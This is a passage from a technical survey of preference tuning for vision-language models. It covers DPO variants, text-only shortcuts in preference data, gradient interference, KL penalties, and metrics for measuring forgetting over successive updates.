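Even if easy pairs cause the damage, models trained without them all scored well below DA-DPO on GQA and SEED-Bench. Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of pairs and ran plain DPO on the rest. The models scored 53.4, 53.3 and 56.3 on GQA, and 50.3, 51.1 and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. The suggested reason is that deletion also removes useful variety.

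It is hard to tell whether deletion helped, because GQA and SEED-Bench scores moved in opposite directions against both baselines. Compared with the released plain-DPO weights, GQA rose by 8 to 11 points and SEED-Bench fell by 5 to 7. Compared with the plain run at $\beta=0.2$, GQA fell by 2 to 5 points and SEED-Bench rose by 2 to 4.

A more direct experiment ranked the pairs by difficulty and trained the model separately on each quarter of the data. With CLIP's ranking, the two hardest quarters reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 54.7% to 41.3% and 43.0%, while the easiest quarter reduced it only to 52.7%. With LLaVA's ranking, the quarters showed no clear trend. The experiment measured only hallucination, so the claim that the easiest pairs do the most harm is still an inference from the success of reweighting. The same models' scores on GQA and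 SEED-Bench would show whether it is true.

Very hard pairs can also be a problem. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the rejected answer is correct in some of their hardest pairs. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, had a similar labeling problem with pairs sampled from the model itself. They used an object detector to measure what share of the objects mentioned in each answer were not in the image, and labeled the answer with the lower share as preferred. Many pairs tied, so their labels were random. When they discarded the ties, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 22.8% to 18.4%.

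Coverage of real objects also fell, from 50.1% to 48.7%, compared with 51.7% before tuning. An answer that names only the most obvious objects scores well under this rule, so a model can raise its score by being more cautious about every image.

### When the text gives the label away

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often text alone predicts the label in three preference datasets: VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID (whose rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations inserted). For each dataset, they turned InternVL2-8B into a reward model and counted how often it scored the chosen answer higher on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

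| Accuracy, % | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Images in training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No images at all | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing every image lowered accuracy by less than two points. But the learned rules did not transfer well. Average accuracy for the models given images fell from 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on to 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID but scored as low as 47.8% elsewhere, slightly worse than guessing.

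Length partly explains how text-only models can identify the chosen answer. The chosen answer was longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a length rule that works on one set fails on the other. But the text-only models remained accurate on pairs balanced for length, so they must also use other cues. In POVID, for instance, rejected answers often include unrequested descriptive details.

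Answer length also affects difficulty scores in DA-DPO. LLaVA's score is a sum over tokens, so a longer rejected answer makes a pair look easier. Dividing the score by length changed the results little, with GQA at 60.0 and SEED-Bench at 64.1, so DA-DPO's benefits do not seem to depend on this bias.

### Why the DPO loss allows it

The experiments by Li and colleagues use separate reward models, but DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry loss, with the log-ratio taking the place of the reward. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, explain the weakness by splitting the log-ratio into two parts:

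$$\rho(y,m)=b(y)+v(y,m)$$

The part $b(y)$ depends only on the question, the answer and other context that does not require reading the image, while $v(y,m)$ depends on what is in the image. For one image and two answers, the gap is

$$\rho(y_w,m)-\rho(y_l,m)=[b(y_w)-b(y_l)]+[v(y_w,m)-v(y_l,m)]$$

Training can widen this gap by changing only the first bracket. Suppose the question is "What colour is the kettle?", the chosen answer is "silver" and the rejected answer is "green". The model can lower the loss by making "silver" more likely for every kettle, whatever the picture shows.

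In a related argument, *P2-DPO* divides the weights into a vision-dominant set and a language-dominant set. It argues that a preference pair gives the vision-dominant weights little gradient signal when its two answers depend on the image in nearly the same way. It presents this part of its analysis as a heuristic.

### Removing the image from training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested the shortcut by training a VLM, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. They then tested both models with images. On MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did as well as the other or slightly better.

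The equal scores are weak evidence that DPO had learned little from the images, because the test had few questions and DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28. The comparison would be more convincing on a task where DPO with images had produced a large gain.

Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the usual loss. The first keeps the chosen answer fixed and compares two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w,m_w)-\rho(y_w,m_l)]\big)$$

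where $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ a random crop of less than 20% of it. In the notation above, $b(y_w)$ appears in both log-ratios and cancels, so making the answer more likely for every image cannot lower this term.

The second term is an anchor on the chosen answer, similar to the one in OPA-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w,m_w)-\delta\big)$$

With $\delta$ at 0, as in their experiments, it discourages likelihood displacement but does not rule it out.

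| Bunny-v1.0-3B | Untuned | Plain DPO | DPO + anchor | DPO + image comparison | Full mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.96 |
| Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an invented object | 43.0 | 44.3 | 40.3 | 34.3 | 27.0 |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor, and the two work best together. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the Object HalBench hallucination rate fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with plain DPO and to 35.7% with mDPO. mDPO's biggest improvement on MMHalBench was on questions that assume something false about the picture, where Bunny's score rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with plain DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. This is what one would expect if the model relied more on the image.

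Some of the improvement came with losses on other measures. Bunny's coverage of real objects on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, and its score on questions about object attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08, though there are only 12 such questions. Wang and colleagues used only hallucination tests, so their results do not show whether looking at the image more closely prevents losses on tasks like GQA.

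### A corrupted image can teach a new shortcut

A cropped image differs from the original in more than its content, so a model may learn to recognise the crop instead of checking the answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoid this with Pair-DPO, which uses pairs of real microscope slides of tumours. The slides in each pair come from two patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same site, whose pathology reports give opposite answers to one question, such as whether dead tissue is present or absent. The model learns to give each answer a higher probability on the slide it matches than on the other slide.

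Each training method started from the same supervised checkpoint and ran for 2,000 steps. The main measure of image use, evidence-weighted accuracy, is high only when a model is accurate and also does better with the slide than with a blank image. It rose from 12.7 to 13.9 with mDPO's image comparison and to 15.3 with Pair-DPO, though the margins of error overlap. A second measure, sensitivity, is how much the model's answer probabilities change when one slide of a pair replaces the other. It was 0.072 at the start, 0.084 after more supervised training, 0.090 with mDPO's image comparison added and 0.108 with Pair-DPO.

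When all 2,000 steps used only the image comparison, Pair-DPO reached 0.190, while the mDPO version fell from 0.072 to 0.067. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mDPO version had learned to detect damaged slides. The fall is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that this training did not make the model more sensitive to the slide. Their mDPO version also removes pieces of tissue instead of cropping a photograph, which could make the damage easier to spot.

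The method also worked on ordinary photographs. On NaturalBench, where the same question has different answers for two images, Pair-DPO raised sensitivity in eight VLMs by 6–25% over supervised training on the same data. Accuracy on individual questions rose by at most 1.7 points. The training pairs also came from NaturalBench, so these are gains on the target task.

### Context blindness and C²-DPO

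Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, studied a different kind of context. Their training prompts contain an image, a question and an extra caption that describes the image correctly. They define the contextual preference gain as

$$\mathrm{CPG}=\Delta(x,m,c)-\Delta(x,m,\varnothing)$$

where $\Delta$ is the scaled margin between the chosen and rejected answers, $c$ is the caption and $\varnothing$ means that the caption is missing. After standard DPO and two of its variants, CPG was close to zero. Across models, higher CPG went with less hallucination. Ko and colleagues call the low values context blindness.

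But the model is given the image both with and without the caption. If it already extracts everything the caption mentions from the image, removing the caption should not change its preference. A value near zero is therefore not necessarily a failure, and it does not show that the model ignores the image.

Their method, C²-DPO, has three loss terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,m,c)-\lambda_c\log\sigma(\mathrm{CPG})+\lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,m,\varnothing)$$

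The first is ordinary DPO with the caption, and the second rewards a larger margin when the caption is present. The third keeps the model preferring the chosen response even without the caption, because the model could otherwise raise CPG by doing worse when the caption is missing.

The table compares C²-DPO with plain DPO, which uses the same preference data without captions, and with C-DPO, which includes the captions but uses the ordinary loss.

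| Model and test | Untuned | Plain DPO | C-DPO | C²-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: Object HalBench, % (lower is better) | 52.7 | 27.4 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: AMBER, % of descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5 | 25.5 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
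| Qwen2-VL-2B: Object HalBench, % (lower is better) | 16.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B: AMBER, % of descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5 | 39.9 | 17.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B: ScienceQA | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B: MM-Vet | 49.9 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B: TextVQA | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

On Object HalBench, plain DPO accounts for the largest part of the drop in hallucination, adding the captions accounts for most of the rest, and the new loss terms contribute little. C-DPO already reached hallucination rates of 5.9% and 2.5%, even though its CPG stayed near or below zero. The further drop from 2.5% to 1.6%, which Ko and colleagues report as a 36% reduction, is about three descriptions if the test has its usual 300.

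The general scores are more relevant to regression. Scores on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, did not drop with any of the three methods, and ScienceQA scores rose slightly with all of them. Plain DPO preserved these scores as well as C²-DPO did, so the terms C²-DPO adds cannot explain why they held up. The preference data and the light training (one pass with LoRA) are more likely explanations. Low CPG also does not by itself lower scores on other tasks, at least on these three tests.

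### Whether text shortcuts harm other tasks

The closest evidence of harm comes from Li, Wen and colleagues, who had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Without this selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, and 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench. Selecting with the reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score to 39.9, and selecting with the one trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score to 69.6. Selecting with the one trained on VLFeedback raised both scores, to 49.0 and 80.5.

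They then retrained the reward models on the same data while giving more weight to pairs that a text-only model got wrong. Each pair's weight was the text-only model's share of the two models' combined loss. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by about one point on familiar ones. The two drops also disappeared, with MM-Vet at 44.5 and LLaVA-Bench at 73.8. Text shortcuts in preference data can therefore lead to worse answers on other tasks. However, the reward models only select among the VLM's existing answers and leave its weights unchanged. We can only infer that DPO does similar damage through the weights, which is plausible because it learns from the same pairs with the same kind of loss.

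*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO and tested how a VLM responds when text and an image give conflicting evidence. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last. DPO on 1,834 preference pairs made it follow misleading images less often overall. It relied slightly less on the image when the image came last, and even more on the text when the text came last. The training seems to have shifted the model towards text in general instead of teaching it to identify which source was right. This shift could reduce accuracy on charts and scanned documents, where the answer is often only in the image.

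## How updates on one task change answers on another

A VLM uses the same weights for every question. A training step that changes how it describes photographs therefore also changes how it reads charts or counts objects, even if the preference data contains no charts. When a step on one task makes the model worse at another, researchers call it interference.

### Opposed gradients

Let $L_A$ be the loss on the training task, $L_B$ the loss on another task, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ their gradients. Gradient descent on task A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. For a small step, the losses change by approximately

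$$\Delta L_A\approx-\eta\,\|g_A\|^2,\qquad \Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,g_A\!\cdot g_B$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, with task gradients $g_A=(2,1)$ and $g_B=(-1,1)$ and learning rate $\eta=0.1$. The inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is −1, so a step on task A lowers task A's loss by 0.5 and raises task B's loss by 0.1. If $g_B$ were $(1,1)$, the inner product would be 3 and the same step would lower task B's loss by 0.3.

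Two tasks with opposed gradients can still improve together. A step on the sum of the two losses follows $g_A+g_B=(1,2)$ and lowers task A's loss by 0.4 and task B's by 0.1. Task B got worse in the first case because the training data did not include it.

If a model has already learned task B well, $g_B$ is close to zero and so is the first-order effect. Any increase in loss then comes from the curvature of $L_B$, which adds $\tfrac12 d^\top\!H_B\,d$, where $d$ is the total movement of the weights and $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much it raises the loss. If the curvature is 4 along one weight and 0.01 along another, moving the first by 0.5 raises task B's loss by 0.5, but moving the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.001.

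### Gradients in a model that also generates images

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured the gradients of two DPO tasks in Janus-Pro, an open model that answers questions about images and generates images from text. To generate an image, its language model predicts a sequence of 576 discrete tokens one by one, as it does with words. The two tasks use separate image encoders but share the language model.

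LoRA adapters were trained on 1,300 pairs of written answers and 288 pairs of images. In each image pair, the chosen image was a real photograph and the rejected one was generated by the model.

The two gradients were almost perpendicular. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Over 200 measurements, the average was −0.0001 in the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.003 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Each gradient came from a single pair, so it was noisy. Even gradients from two pairs of written answers had an average cosine of only 0.04, and those from two pairs of images 0.006. Dividing by the geometric mean of those two values gives a rough estimate of the underlying cosine, if the noise is independent between pairs. The estimate is near zero for the larger model and about −0.2 for the smaller one, assuming similar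 noise there, so the smaller model's two gradients may have conflicted mildly.

The image gradient was about 14 times as large as the written-answer gradient in the 7B model and 11 times as large in the 1B model, mainly because an image has 576 tokens and a written answer only 30 to 100. Rao and Rachuri conclude that the image gradient overwhelmed the written-answer gradient. They used the AdamW optimizer and capped the overall gradient size. Both rescale the step according to the combined gradient, so a large image gradient can shrink the part of the step that improves written answers. In plain gradient descent, a perpendicular gradient would not slow progress on the other task, however large it was.

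| Training | 7B: answers | 7B: images | 1B: answers | 1B: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 26.87 | 2.57 | 25.10 |
| Answer pairs only | 2.75 | 26.82 | 2.95 | 24.85 |
| Image pairs only | 2.50 | 26.74 | 2.56 | 24.13 |
| Both, equal weights | 2.49 | 26.93 | 2.71 | 24.64 |
| Both, weighted to balance the gradients | 2.50 | 27.02 | 2.75 | 24.39 |

The answer score counts correct facts on a scale from 0 to 6, and the image score measures how well the image matches its prompt. Training on answer pairs improved answers in both models, with no clear harm to images. Adding the image pairs removed the whole improvement in answers in the 7B model. Balancing the gradients recovered almost none of it, so the difference in gradient size may not be the full explanation.

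Training on image pairs alone did not harm answers, but it hardly changed the 7B model, so it could not have caused much interference. The loss stayed at 0.691, close to the 0.693 of an untrained DPO model, and the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.041 per sequence, compared with 3.84 after training on answer pairs.

These results may not apply to a VLM that only writes text. Rao and Rachuri suggest that Janus-Pro's separate encoders keep the two gradients from overlapping. Describing a photograph and answering a GQA question use the same encoder and the same kind of output, so their gradients may overlap more, whether aligned or opposed. Repeating the measurement on those two tasks would show whether opposed gradients contributed to the drop in GQA scores after DPO on LLaVA-1.5.

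### Why a KL penalty does not protect other tasks

The KL penalty in RLHF and GRPO applies only to the current training prompts, and the same weight change can affect the model's answers to other prompts much more.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the difference between their scores is a weight times a number that depends on the prompt. This number is 1 for a training prompt and 5 for a prompt from an older task. The weight starts at 0, so both answers have a probability of 0.5. If training raises the weight to 0.2, one answer's probability rises to 0.55 on the training prompt and 0.73 on the older one. The KL divergence between the original and updated models is 0.005 on the training prompt and 0.12 on the older one, but the penalty includes only the 0.005 because it is computed on training prompts.

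Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this argument for VLMs trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They contrast two quantities:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{new}}}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\big]}_{\text{GRPO's penalty}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]}_{\text{drift on the old task}}$$

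Here $x$ includes the image, $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{new}}$ and $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the prompts for the new and old tasks, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model before the update. The penalty is a good proxy for drift on the old task only when the two sets of prompts are similar.

Luo and colleagues tested the penalty by training Qwen3-VL models on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, using GRPO with and without it. They conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn, but their results are more favourable to it than that conclusion suggests.

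| Average accuracy over five tasks, % | 4B, with KL | 4B, without | 2B, with KL | 2B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training on each task | 58.7 | 59.3 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| At the end of the sequence | 52.2 | 48.5 | 42.3 | 44.3 |
| Difference | 6.5 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 11.6 |

At both sizes, the model lost less with the penalty. The 4B model learned almost as much as without it and finished 3.7 points higher. The 2B model learned much less, so it finished lower. The penalty seems to reduce forgetting without preventing it, and sometimes it also greatly reduces learning.

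### How much loss a given drift allows

Drift on the old task does limit how much a model can lose there. Luo and colleagues prove that

$$|\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})-\eta_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi_\theta)|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $\eta_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a model's average reward on the old task, $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same question, and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on old-task prompts, measured along answers that the old model writes.

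The proof has three steps:

1. The difference in average reward is at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers.
2. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers. Jensen's inequality extends the result from one prompt to the average over prompts.
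3. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, or $H\bar D$ on average.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then $B=1$. With $H=100$ and $\bar D=0.0002$, the bound is $\sqrt{50\times0.0002}=0.1$, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. With $\bar D=0.01$, it can fall by up to 71 points, and above 0.02 the bound no longer limits the drop.

| Average KL per token on the old task | Largest drop, 2-token answers | 100-token answers | 1,000-token answers |
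|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.4 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 71 points | No limit |
| 0.039 | 20 points | No limit | No limit |

The last row uses the KL divergence that Yang and colleagues measured on hallucination-corrected answers after applying DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Drift on an old task could be larger or smaller. If it were the same, the bound would be informative for short-answer tests such as GQA, but not for long descriptions or chains of reasoning.

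The bound is only an upper limit, so a model can drift a long way by rewording its answers and still get every question right. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the bound applies to DPO and SFT as well as reinforcement learning.

For a small change $d$ from the old weights, the drift is approximately $\bar D\approx\tfrac12 d^\top\!F\,d$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old model's answers on the old task are to each weight. This is the curvature effect from the two-weight example. Doubling $d$ quadruples this KL divergence and doubles the drop that the bound allows. Luo and colleagues base their training method, Continual Policy Optimization, on this approximation.

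### Why on-policy training often forgets less

Reinforcement learning often reduces performance on other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, even when both reach the same score on the new task. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the model stays closer to the original in KL divergence, it learns from its own current answers, or it receives no update when all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward.

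Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a question has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 under the original model, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can raise the two correct answers to 0.8 and 0.2, keeping their ratio, for a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If the training set for supervised fine-tuning always gives the less likely answer, the model has to raise that answer's probability from 0.1 to 1, for a divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct solution with the lowest divergence from the original model.

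*RL's Razor* compared GRPO with SFT on a text-only, 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and on a robot-control model. GRPO preserved earlier abilities better, even though it had no explicit KL penalty. To find out why, the paper trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much worse the network became at recognising clothes. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained only 34–58%. In the language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

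In a more direct test, SFT used the correct digit labels calculated to require the smallest KL change, and the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. At least in this small network, SFT can therefore preserve earlier abilities if its target answers are close enough to what the model already produces.

KL on the current task can predict forgetting without being a good target for a penalty, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the claim that it is the wrong thing to control. When several methods train one model on the same task, those that change its answers more on that task probably also change them more on other tasks. This relationship could be much weaker when the training tasks differ.

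*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in text-only Llama and Qwen models, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For example, training Llama-3.2-1B on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no loss on other tasks. Training it on instruction following with SFT produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, but lowered performance on other tasks by 26.2 points. These comparisons mix different training tasks, so KL divergence and forgetting could still be closely related within each task.

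Chen and colleagues instead credit on-policy data, and tested this by removing other parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each answer's reward with the group average. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, REINFORCE raised its MMLU score by 8.6 points with no loss on other tasks, while SFT raised it by 11.1 points with a loss of 38.5 points on other tasks.

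Their most informative test changes only how recent the answers are. In one version, the model was trained with SFT on correct answers it had generated before training, and it still forgot a great deal. In the other, it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This version roughly matched or exceeded the target accuracy of ordinary SFT and forgot little or no more than GRPO. Both versions used SFT, so the fresh answers are the most likely cause of the improvement.

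In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, however, on-policy reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target behaviour was far from anything the model already did. The results of Luo and colleagues, who used tasks unfamiliar to the models, are consistent with this.

**GRPO's reward produces no update when all answers score alike.** Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual question-answering datasets in turn. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is about +2.6 and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward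 produces no update. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would still push the model towards the dataset's answer.

Lai and colleagues sorted training questions by whether the original model ever answered them correctly. Training was stable on questions the model had answered correctly at least once. Training on questions it had never answered correctly helped at first, but then accuracy fell. A mix of both groups worked about as well as the easier questions.

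This test measures learning on the new task, so it is only indirect evidence about forgetting. Questions with no correct answers also had an effect, although in theory they should produce no update. The reward may explain this, because 10% of it was for correct formatting. If all eight answers are wrong but only some are well formatted, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards turns that minor difference into a full-sized update.

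Two other results count against this explanation. REINFORCE still updates the model when every answer is right, yet it caused little forgetting in experiments by Chen and colleagues. When Lai and colleagues removed questions on which the model earned too little reward, the average drop from each task's best score grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing those questions should have made little difference if they had been producing no updates.

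Of the three explanations, fresh on-policy data has the strongest evidence, because changing only the data changed the amount of forgetting. The data may have this effect partly by keeping the KL change small. Skipped updates could also contribute, but no experiment here isolates their effect on older tasks.

### What happened without the KL penalty

Lai and colleagues also trained the VLM without the KL penalty and, in a separate run, without asking it to reason before answering. They then tested general abilities with and without reasoning prompts. MMLU-Pro is a harder, text-only version of MMLU.

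| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without KL | GRPO without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven trained tasks | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| POPE, with reasoning prompts | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 | 85.3 |
| POPE, direct answers | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning prompts | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answers | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
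| MMMU, with reasoning prompts | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| MMMU, direct answers | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 51.6 |

Removing the KL penalty lowered average accuracy on the trained tasks by only half a point. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning preserves performance on these tasks, which agrees with the text-only results of Chen and colleagues. But training without the penalty became unstable late in the sequence and had to be restarted several times from earlier checkpoints, so the score of 59.5 comes from the runs that eventually worked.

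The penalty mattered more for tasks outside the training data. Without it, POPE accuracy fell from 86.6 to 74.2 with reasoning prompts but rose from 82.2 to 87.6 with direct answers, so a test with direct answers alone would have shown an improvement. The direct answers suggest that the model could still recognise the objects in POPE's questions, but Lai and colleagues report notable hallucination when it wrote out its reasoning first.

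The KL penalty was not needed to retain the trained tasks, but it seems to have prevented a large loss on POPE, which was not in the training data. POPE's questions about everyday photographs resemble some of the training questions, such as those in GQA, so in this case KL on current prompts may be a reasonable proxy for drift elsewhere. The result comes from a single training sequence with restarts and needs repeating.

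### What carries over to DPO

DPO changes shared weights, so interference and the bound on old-task loss apply to it directly. It mostly lacks the protection that comes from on-policy reinforcement learning because it never samples from the model during training, even though its loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty.

This matters when probability moves to an answer outside the pair. In the earlier example, training a model to prefer "silver" to "grey" made "red" more likely. On-policy reinforcement learning would soon sample "red", give it no reward and lower its probability. DPO has no such correction, because "red" does not appear in the data.

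Sampling preference pairs from the model before training may not be enough to prevent forgetting. In their first SFT experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own answers, but this still caused severe forgetting because the answers became out of date as the model changed. If the same is true of DPO, developers would need to generate new pairs during training, perhaps once per pass through the data.

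DPO also lacks the zero update that Lai and colleagues describe. At the start of training, a preference pair produces an update even if its two answers are equally good or the model already answers correctly.

In the closest experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the text-only Qwen model on science questions with SimPO, which learns from stored pairs of answers, as DPO does, but uses no reference model. SimPO's balance of learning and forgetting resembled that of SFT. Two on-policy methods did better, including one that never trained against wrong answers. Learning from rejected answers therefore did not protect the model's other abilities.

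DPO could do better than SimPO because its reference model discourages large changes, at least on the training pairs. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, plain DPO changed LLaVA-1.5-7B much less than supervised training did, though it used a far lower learning rate. Researchers could test whether DPO also limits changes on other tasks by training copies of one VLM separately with DPO, SFT and GRPO to the same target score, then measuring KL divergence and accuracy on GQA.

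## How losses are measured over successive updates

Comparing scores before and after a single update is enough to measure its effect. In a series, later updates can add to or undo the effects of earlier ones, so researchers test the model on every task after each update and record the scores in a table.

### The accuracy table

The table has one row per update and one column per task, plus a row for the model before any training. In this invented example, the first update trains the model on task 1, the second on task 2 and the third on task 3.

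| Accuracy, % | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| After training on task 1 | 75 | 48 | 38 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 68 | 35 |
| After training on task 3 | 66 | 62 | 60 |

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after update $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Two averages summarise the table:

$$\text{final average}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j},\qquad \text{average just after training}=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{j,j}$$

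The final average is (66 + 62 + 60)/3 = 62.7. The average just after training is (75 + 68 + 60)/3 = 67.7, which is what the model would have scored at the end if it had kept everything it learned.

Backward transfer is the average of the change in each task's score, $a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}$, from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence. Harmon and colleagues trace the measure to a 2017 paper by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. In the example, task 1 lost 9 points, task 2 lost 6, and task 3 could not lose any because no training came after it. The average is −5.0 over all three tasks and −7.5 over the first two.

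Papers differ in how many tasks they divide by, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *SEFE*, Chen and colleagues divide by all eight of their tasks and report −30.4 for full fine-tuning. Dividing by seven would give −34.8.

The forgetting measure that Lai and colleagues use compares the final score with the best score since the task's own training, and also divides by the total number of tasks. It gives −5.0 here too, because tasks 1 and 2 peaked right after their own training. If task 1 had risen to 80 after the second update, the forgetting measure would be −6.7 and backward transfer would still be −5.0. Backward transfer also reflects improvements on earlier tasks from later training, so it can be positive. The forgetting measure cannot, because the final score is one of the scores from which the best is chosen.

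Papers also differ in how they average scores over the whole sequence. Luo and colleagues average each task's scores from the time it is trained onwards, then average across tasks, which gives 65.1 for the example. *SEFE* averages the scores for all tasks learned so far at each update, then averages those values across updates, which gives 68.9.

### Losses that these measures miss

The model's score on task 3 fell from 40 to 38 and then to 35 before it had trained on that task, and rose to 60 after training. None of the measures above includes the scores from before training, so they don't show the earlier loss.

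This omission matters a great deal for preference tuning because most of the tasks at risk are ones that no update targets. If developers tune a VLM on three sets of image descriptions in turn, no step trains on GQA, so GQA has no "just after training" score. Any loss on GQA appears only if the table has a column for GQA and a row for the starting model.

The starting score also has to be measured with the same prompt as the later scores. Luo and colleagues list two sets of starting scores for Qwen3-VL-4B, one above the SFT results and one above the reinforcement learning results, presumably because the two kinds of training use different prompts. On medical questions, the untuned model scores 57.4 in one set and 48.7 in the other. After the full SFT sequence, it scores 52.1, a loss of 5.3 points from 57.4 but a gain of 3.4 from 48.7.

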